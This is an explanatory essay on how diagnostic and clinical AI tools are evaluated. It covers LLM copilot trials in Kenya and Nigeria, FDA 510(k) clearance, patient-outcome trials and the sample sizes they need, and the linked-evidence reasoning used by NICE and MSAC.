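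Using a language model as the grader could make this worse. In the first Penda study, the tool was associated with 13% fewer treatment errors when physicians graded the notes, but 22% fewer when GPT-4.1 graded them and 19% fewer when o3 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because officers with AI Consult had been writing notes for a language model to check. They also suggest using models to grade more visits, because the models agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another. But physicians and models grading the same incomplete notes can agree and still be wrong about the patient.

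Records are still useful for finding some errors, such as a drug that does not fit the recorded diagnosis, and reviewers can check thousands of visits at modest cost. To test the grades based on these records, researchers could have a second clinician examine a random sample of the same patients, with laboratory tests whether or not anyone had ordered them at the original visit. If the grades matched the results in that sample, researchers would have more reason to trust them for the other patients.

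### Newer models

All three studies used models that are now old. Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o. The Nigerian study, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), used a September 2024 version of o1-mini, according to its registry entry. Penda chose GPT-4o over models that reason for longer because the advice had to arrive before the officer had explained the plan to the patient. A newer model might reason better in the same few seconds.

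Better advice would probably matter more in Nigeria, where many suggestions moved the plan away from the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues tested whether poor notes caused this by giving the same model the physician's description of each patient. Its advice on laboratory tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan further from the physician's. A newer model might interpret the same description better and follow instructions about what to leave out.

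OpenAI wrote in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor." This fits the red alerts in Kenya fairly well, since the panel approved of 92% of them and officers fully followed only a fifth, but it does not fit the Nigerian results. Even in Kenya, the panel rated only the alerts that the software raised, so its approval provides little evidence about serious problems that the software missed and a stronger model might catch.

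*Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compares five newer models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. It has the same limits as the other tests on written cases.

Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician not involved in the Kenyan trial, suggested to NPR that AI might instead draft notes or talk to patients itself, which could let clinics see more people. Software that questions patients directly might also pick up symptoms that a hurried health worker never records. If the main benefit is that more people get care, a trial like the Kenyan one would miss it, because it compared only people who had reached a clinic.

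## FDA clearance on accuracy evidence, and when such evidence is enough

In the United States, a company can usually start selling diagnostic software without running a trial that follows patients, as the one in Kenya did. The FDA clears most AI devices through a route called 510(k), which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. Broadly, the two must have the same purpose, and any technical differences must not make the new product less safe or effective.

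Accuracy data usually satisfy this requirement because companies claim that their software helps with a diagnostic task, not that it improves patients' health. If the predicate helps radiologists find lung nodules on CT scans, the new product has to help them find nodules about as well. A reader comparison, or a test of the software alone on stored scans, measures this directly. The company does not claim that the software will reduce lung cancer deaths, so the FDA does not require it to prove that.

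Two other routes require more evidence, but few AI devices take them. A new kind of device with no predicate can go through De Novo review, in which the company has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue that 510(k) lets gaps in the evidence carry over from one product to the next. If nobody tested whether the first product helped patients, a second can still reach the market by matching it, and a third by matching the second.

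The public record often lacks even accuracy data. In a study of 903 AI devices, clinical performance studies were available for only 505 at the time of FDA clearance (reported in RAPS, 2025).

### Three devices out of 1,357

In PLOS Digital Health in August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues analysed all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, of which 78% were for radiology. They could link 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results in the trial registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. For three devices (0.2%), the trial's main outcome was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another surrogate.

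These numbers depend on how the researchers searched. They used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages for 510(k) devices, then checked the trials by hand. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and manufacturers together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

A search like this can miss many studies. Companies prepare the summary for the clearance application, so it is unlikely to mention a trial that began later. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registrations only on ClinicalTrials.gov, but LungIMPACT, for example, is listed in the ISRCTN registry. They also acknowledge that they could not open every summary page and did not search systematically for unregistered studies.

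The analysis appears to have missed a considerable number of trials. It found 34 for all of medicine, but researchers have run more than 40 randomised trials of polyp detection software alone. Some of those trials tested products that are not on sale in the United States, but probably not all of them did.

The count of three devices is therefore best treated as a minimum. The researchers also classified each trial by its main outcome, so a trial that counted deaths as a secondary outcome would not qualify. But a trial qualified whatever its result, so the three devices did not necessarily help patients. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant devices, the true figure would be about 30, or 2% of the total, so most cleared devices probably have no public evidence on patient outcomes.

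AI may not be unusual in this. The analysis had no comparison group of other medical devices. *Linking the evidence*, a review of 149 official assessments of medical tests of all kinds from 2005 to 2010, found that 71 reported only accuracy and 17 reported both accuracy and health outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues also draw somewhat too sharp a contrast with drugs, because regulators approve some drugs on surrogate outcomes.

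The count also does not show that the FDA broke its own rules or that the devices do not work. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers, says that "clearance is the beginning of due diligence, not the end". He suggests that a radiology practice ask the seller for the trial's registration number and main outcome, and ask whether the trial's patients resembled the practice's own and who was excluded. The last question matters because a third of the radiology trials and 42% of the cardiovascular ones excluded pregnant women, and nearly all the trials excluded children.

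The FDA also collects reports of faults after a device goes on sale. In a study that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, 6% of 950 AI devices had been involved in a recall, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Recalls help identify software that malfunctions, but not software that works as designed and makes no difference to patients.

### What trials across medicine have measured

Searching for published trials gives a fuller picture than starting from a list of devices. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 randomised trials published between 2018 and November 2023. In 46 of them, the main outcome was diagnostic yield or performance, such as the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 of the 86 trials, and four research groups or companies ran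 24 of those 37.

The main result favoured AI in 70 of the 86 trials (81%), though Han and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results. Their figures do not show success becoming rarer as outcomes get closer to the patient. AI did well in 35 of the 46 trials of diagnostic performance, 17 of the 18 trials of how well care was managed, and 12 of the 15 trials of patients' behaviour or symptoms.

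This is weaker support for diagnostic AI than it seems. The trials of care management included systems that adjust insulin doses or warn of falling blood pressure during surgery. These systems act on the treatment itself, so few steps separate their output from the patient. The trials were also small, with a median of 359 patients. If 10% of patients would normally have a bad outcome, a trial of that size could reliably detect a reduction only if the rate fell to about 3%.

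More recent reviews of particular settings found little evidence on patient outcomes. Jain and colleagues looked for studies of AI that clinicians had used in real primary care and found 10 published up to the end of 2025. Two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither found a benefit. In one, 12% of children with asthma had a flare-up when their doctors had the software, compared with 15% when their doctors did not. The trial had only 184 children, too few to detect a modest effect. In the other, patients with muscle or joint pain were less likely to regain function when their physiotherapists had the software (60% against 70%). But the physiotherapists made little use of it, and the difference was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for one that mattered.

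Both of those systems mainly guided treatment, but a third trial in the same review is more relevant to diagnosis. Software that searched health records for signs of dementia did not increase new diagnoses on its own (10.3% of patients, compared with 12.4% under usual care). When clinics combined it with a questionnaire for patients, the share was 15.4%. None of the reported groups received the questionnaire alone, so the questionnaire may have produced most of the gain.

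Wadie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of portable imaging, with a median sensitivity of 93.6% and a median specificity of 90.6%. Thirteen of the studies measured an aspect of the process of care, such as time to diagnosis, four recorded what clinicians did with the result, and none measured patient outcomes. Fourteen had a high or very high risk of bias.

### What health services ask before they pay

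A health service deciding whether to buy a product usually asks for more evidence than a regulator deciding whether a company may sell it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) asks whether a technology would improve patients' health enough to justify its cost, compared with current care. When no trial has followed patients, its assessments often use a model that combines accuracy data with evidence on treatment. NICE can also recommend limited use while researchers collect the missing evidence. In 2023 it concluded that chest X-ray software for patients referred by GPs needed more research before the NHS used it. Three years later, the British government announced funding to put such software in every English trust.

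Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC), which advises on which tests the public insurance scheme should pay for, has made this approach explicit. Its *Guidelines for preparing* (2024) cover separately the direct evidence of a test's effect on health outcomes, the test's accuracy, and changes in patients' management. *Impact of the "Linked Evidence Approach" Method on Policies* (Merlin, Hiller and Ryan, 2016) explains that assessors first look for trials that followed patients. If those are inadequate, they collect evidence on how accurate the new test is compared with the old one, how it changes doctors' decisions, and how well the resulting treatment works.

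The government made this method compulsory in 2005. Before then, 27% of the committee's decisions granted interim funding, to be reviewed after about five years. Afterwards only 1% did, while the overall share of positive decisions changed little, from 64% to 59%. Merlin and colleagues suggest that linked evidence made the committee less uncertain. That is plausible, but a comparison of two periods cannot rule out that the committee became less willing to fund tests temporarily.

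### The case for relying on accuracy

Running a patient-outcome trial of every test would waste effort. *When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient to Evaluate a Diagnostic Test* (Lord, Irwig and Simes, 2006) makes the best-known argument for this. If a new test finds the same kind of disease as the old one, and trials have already shown that treatment works for those patients, a new trial would mostly repeat the old ones.

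Suppose a screening service replaces the people who grade its retinal photographs with software. If the software refers exactly the same patients as the graders did, and patients get their results at the same time and go to the same clinics, the switch cannot affect their eyesight. Even a very large trial would find only chance differences between the two groups. The software would still be worth having if it were cheaper, and accuracy data would be enough to show that it did no harm.

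The argument also covers tests that are equally sensitive but more specific or safer. A patient who avoids a needless biopsy has benefited, whatever happens later. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, add that the people whom the new test wrongly clears still need checking, because missed or delayed treatment may harm them.

The position is different when the new test is more sensitive, which is what most companies hope to show. The extra patients it finds are people the old test missed, so they were not in the trials that showed the treatment works. They may have milder disease. *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues) gives the example of CT scans for clots in the lungs, which find milder cases than the older type of scan.

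For such patients, Staub and colleagues set two requirements. Their risk without treatment must be high enough to make treatment worthwhile, and the treatment must lower that risk by about the same proportion as in the patients already studied. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by a quarter but kills 10 in every 1,000 patients who take it. Among 1,000 patients with a 20% risk, it prevents 50 deaths and causes 10, so they should take it. If software correctly finds milder cases with a 2% risk, the drug still lowers their risk by a quarter, but it now prevents only 5 deaths per 1,000 patients and still causes 10, so treating them does more harm than good.

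Another, unstated condition is that the rest of the diagnostic pathway stays the same. The older trials show what happens to patients who get the treatment, but not whether a new kind of result will lead doctors to give it.

### The conditions applied to AI tools

Few of the AI tools with large trials meet all three conditions.

| Use of AI | Same kind of disease as before? | Treatment proven for the people it finds? | Rest of the pathway unchanged? |
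|---|---|---|---|
| Reading retinal photographs in place of human graders | Mostly | Yes, when the disease threatens sight | Only if results and referrals work as before |
| Spotting a weak heart on a routine ECG | Often earlier disease, without symptoms | Partly | No, doctors get a new kind of warning |
| Moving suspicious chest X-rays up the queue | Yes | Yes | Yes, which is why faster reports did not bring faster treatment |
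| Marking polyps during colonoscopy | No, most extra finds are small adenomas | Uncertain | Largely, but more people need repeat examinations |
| Replacing most second readings of mammograms | Uncertain, because some extra cancers may be harmless | For cancers that would have caused harm | No, one person reads most images |

The first condition is hard to check from a reader comparison, because two tests with the same sensitivity can detect disease in different people. Researchers need to compare results patient by patient and examine the cases where the tests disagree. For breast cancer, even that is not enough, and only follow-up can show whether the condition is met.

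Most diagnostic AI looks for diseases that doctors already treat, which makes the evidence on treatment better than it would otherwise be. The exception is software that predicts a bad outcome without naming a disease. The Taiwanese system used ECGs to estimate patients' risk of death, but its estimates did not point to a particular treatment. However accurate they were, only a trial could show whether warning doctors would help.

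AI tools fail the third condition most often, because they rarely do exactly what a human reader did at the same point in the pathway. They usually give a result to someone who had none before, give it sooner, or remove a person from the pathway. Accuracy data can therefore understate a tool's benefit as well as overstate it. In the ACCESS trial, an eye examination at the diabetes clinic reached nearly five times as many young people as a referral did. Comparing the examination's sensitivity with an eye specialist's could not have predicted that difference.

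Some evidence suggests that even knowing how a test changes treatment is not enough to show whether it helps patients. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, which covers checklists and scores that help doctors diagnose, cites an analysis of a large sample of randomised trials of diagnostic tests. In that analysis, a test's effect on further tests and treatments did not correlate with its effect on patients' outcomes. This is a reason not to assume that any change in care is an improvement, but it probably overstates the problem. Some tests help by leading to more treatment and others by leading to less, so pooling them could hide a relationship within each kind. Most trials also measure patient outcomes imprecisely, which weakens any correlation.

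### Why a trial of deaths can be impossible

Where accuracy is not enough, the obvious answer is a trial that counts deaths. For many tests nobody could run one. Take the invented AI tool that prevented 0.17 deaths per 10,000 people, with 30 deaths per 10,000 under the old test. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

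Here p₁ is the risk of death with the old test (0.003) and p₂ the risk with the new one (0.002983). The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the tests are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. So

n = 7.84 × 0.005965 ÷ 0.000017² ≈ 162 million

Two groups of that size would together come close to the population of the United States. That size assumes 80% power, the minimum that *Sample Size Calculation for Clinical Trials of Medical Decision Support Systems* advises. At the 90% it recommends, each group would need about 217 million people.

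The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a benefit half as large requires four times as many people. Recruiting people at higher risk helps, but not enough here. If the disease, the deaths and the benefit were all ten times as common, each group would still need about 16 million people.

A trial that measures deaths becomes realistic when many patients are in immediate danger and acting on the diagnostic result makes a large difference. By the same formula, detecting the difference in deaths found in the Taiwanese mortality trial takes about 12,000 people per group. The trial had about 8,000 per group, which helps explain why its confidence interval nearly included no effect.

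A benefit too small for a trial to detect can still be worth having. Preventing 0.17 deaths per 10,000 people would save about 850 lives if a country tested 50 million. But a trial would also miss a harm of that size, so being unable to run one is no reason to assume that a tool helps.

### Choosing a study that can answer the question

Lord, Irwig and Bossuyt (2009), in *Using the Principles of Randomized Controlled Trial Design to Guide Test Evaluation*, suggest designing the ideal trial on paper even if nobody will run it. The evaluator maps the routes patients would take with the old test and the new one, marks each point where they differ, and checks whether existing evidence shows how each difference would affect patients. Researchers then need new studies only for the differences that existing evidence doesn't cover.

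This works well for AI. For chest X-ray alerts, the drawing would show that the software changes only how soon the X-ray is reported. The next question would be whether the CT scan also happens sooner, and a hospital could have answered that from a few months of its own records.

Linked evidence is the cheapest way to fill in the rest, and often the only way to estimate effects that take years to appear, but errors in its assumptions multiply. The 0.17 deaths came from multiplying the 10 extra patients by five assumed shares. If the true value of each share were 20% lower, the tool would prevent only 0.055 deaths. If each were 20% higher, it would prevent 0.42. Small errors in each share can therefore produce estimates nearly eight times apart. A linked estimate is most useful when it reports that range and identifies the least certain assumption.

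Trials of decisions and waiting times can measure that link directly. In the invented example, suppose 29 people per 10,000 start treatment under the old test and 1.7 more start with the AI tool. Detecting this difference takes about 1.6 million people per group, a hundredth of the number needed to detect a difference in deaths. That is still far too many for most researchers to recruit, but the tool in the example has a small effect, and larger effects can be detected in smaller trials. The EAGLE trial, with fewer than 23,000 patients, showed a rise in diagnoses of weak hearts.

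Staub and colleagues advise researchers running such trials to state in advance which change in treatment they expect and why it should help, since a count of all changes would include harmful ones. They also advise recording what doctors actually did. A common, cheaper design instead asks doctors to write down a treatment plan before and after they see the test result. Doctors may be careless with the first plan because they know they can revise it, which makes the test seem more influential than it is.

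Another option is to randomise only patients whose two test results disagree. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* (2025) develops a way to adjust the size of such a trial while it is running, which is useful because nobody knows beforehand how often the tests will disagree or how well patients will do. The design suits software that reads an image patients already have, since the second result costs almost nothing to obtain. It is much less suited to a tool like the AI stethoscope, where the question is whether doctors will use it at all.

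Hospitals can also randomise days or whole clinics. This costs less than randomising individuals and tests the software as staff would really use it. But patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than a patient chosen independently. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of patients in each clinic or day, and r measures how alike they are. With 1,000 patients per clinic and r = 0.01, the trial needs 11 times as many patients. With 50 patients per day and the same r, it needs only 1.5 times as many.

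That favours randomising days, but one day can affect another, as probably happened through the shared queue in LungIMPACT. Doctors may also learn from the software on one day and use what they learned on the next. Randomising clinics avoids most of this but requires many clinics, because with only a few, the groups can easily end up with different kinds of patient.

Introducing the software at sites in random order, as the Veterans Health Administration did, works well for studying decisions, waiting times and early harms, but not for studying cancers that appear ten years later, because the comparison ends once every site has the software.

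Abulibdeh and colleagues propose fixed stages of testing for all AI devices. Companies would first test the software on varied stored data, then run a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and later a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres that measures patient outcomes. Requiring better evidence as a product spreads is sensible, but the numbers have little justification. Abulibdeh and colleagues defend the figure of 500 by noting that most existing trials are smaller, which does not show that 500 is enough. In the Taiwanese hospitals, a trial of 2,000 could detect a fall in deaths only if the software roughly halved them. The Kenyan trial had more than 9,000 patients and was still too small. Setting a sample size without specifying an outcome could produce many inconclusive trials, which companies might present as evidence of safety.

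### Software that changes before the trial ends

Developers often object that the software tested in a trial is outdated by the time the results appear, as happened with MASAI and with the language models in Kenya and Nigeria. Abulibdeh and colleagues list this among the reasons companies do not run trials.

The objection is much stronger when a trial's result depended on the software's own mistakes, as it partly did in Nigeria, than when it depended on whether doctors used the software or what care was available afterward. A more accurate chest X-ray program would not create CT appointments, and a better stethoscope algorithm would not remind doctors to use the stethoscope.

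An update can also rely on the earlier trial. The version tested in that trial serves as the old test, and the conditions of Lord, Irwig and Simes apply again. If the new version flags nearly all the same patients, and the few extra ones have the same kind of disease, accuracy data can be enough to extend the trial's result to the new version. Some updates would fail these conditions even though they improved the area under the curve. A version that found many more small tumours would change who gets treated, and one that flagged twice as many X-rays would change how long everyone waits.

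Under the FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan, a company describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application each time. At present these tests probably measure mostly accuracy. A plan could also require the company to report how many patients the new version flags and how many of them have further tests. Hospitals could collect these figures within weeks.

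A trial can also continue through software updates. A hospital that randomises days to use or not use the software could install each update when it is released and record which version read each image. The overall result would describe a policy of using the current software, which is closer to what a hospital buys than any single version is. With enough patients under each version, researchers could also see whether the effect was growing. This would work best for outcomes that appear within weeks. Cancers and deaths can take years, and by the time researchers know whether the software helped, the version that read the first images will be out of date.
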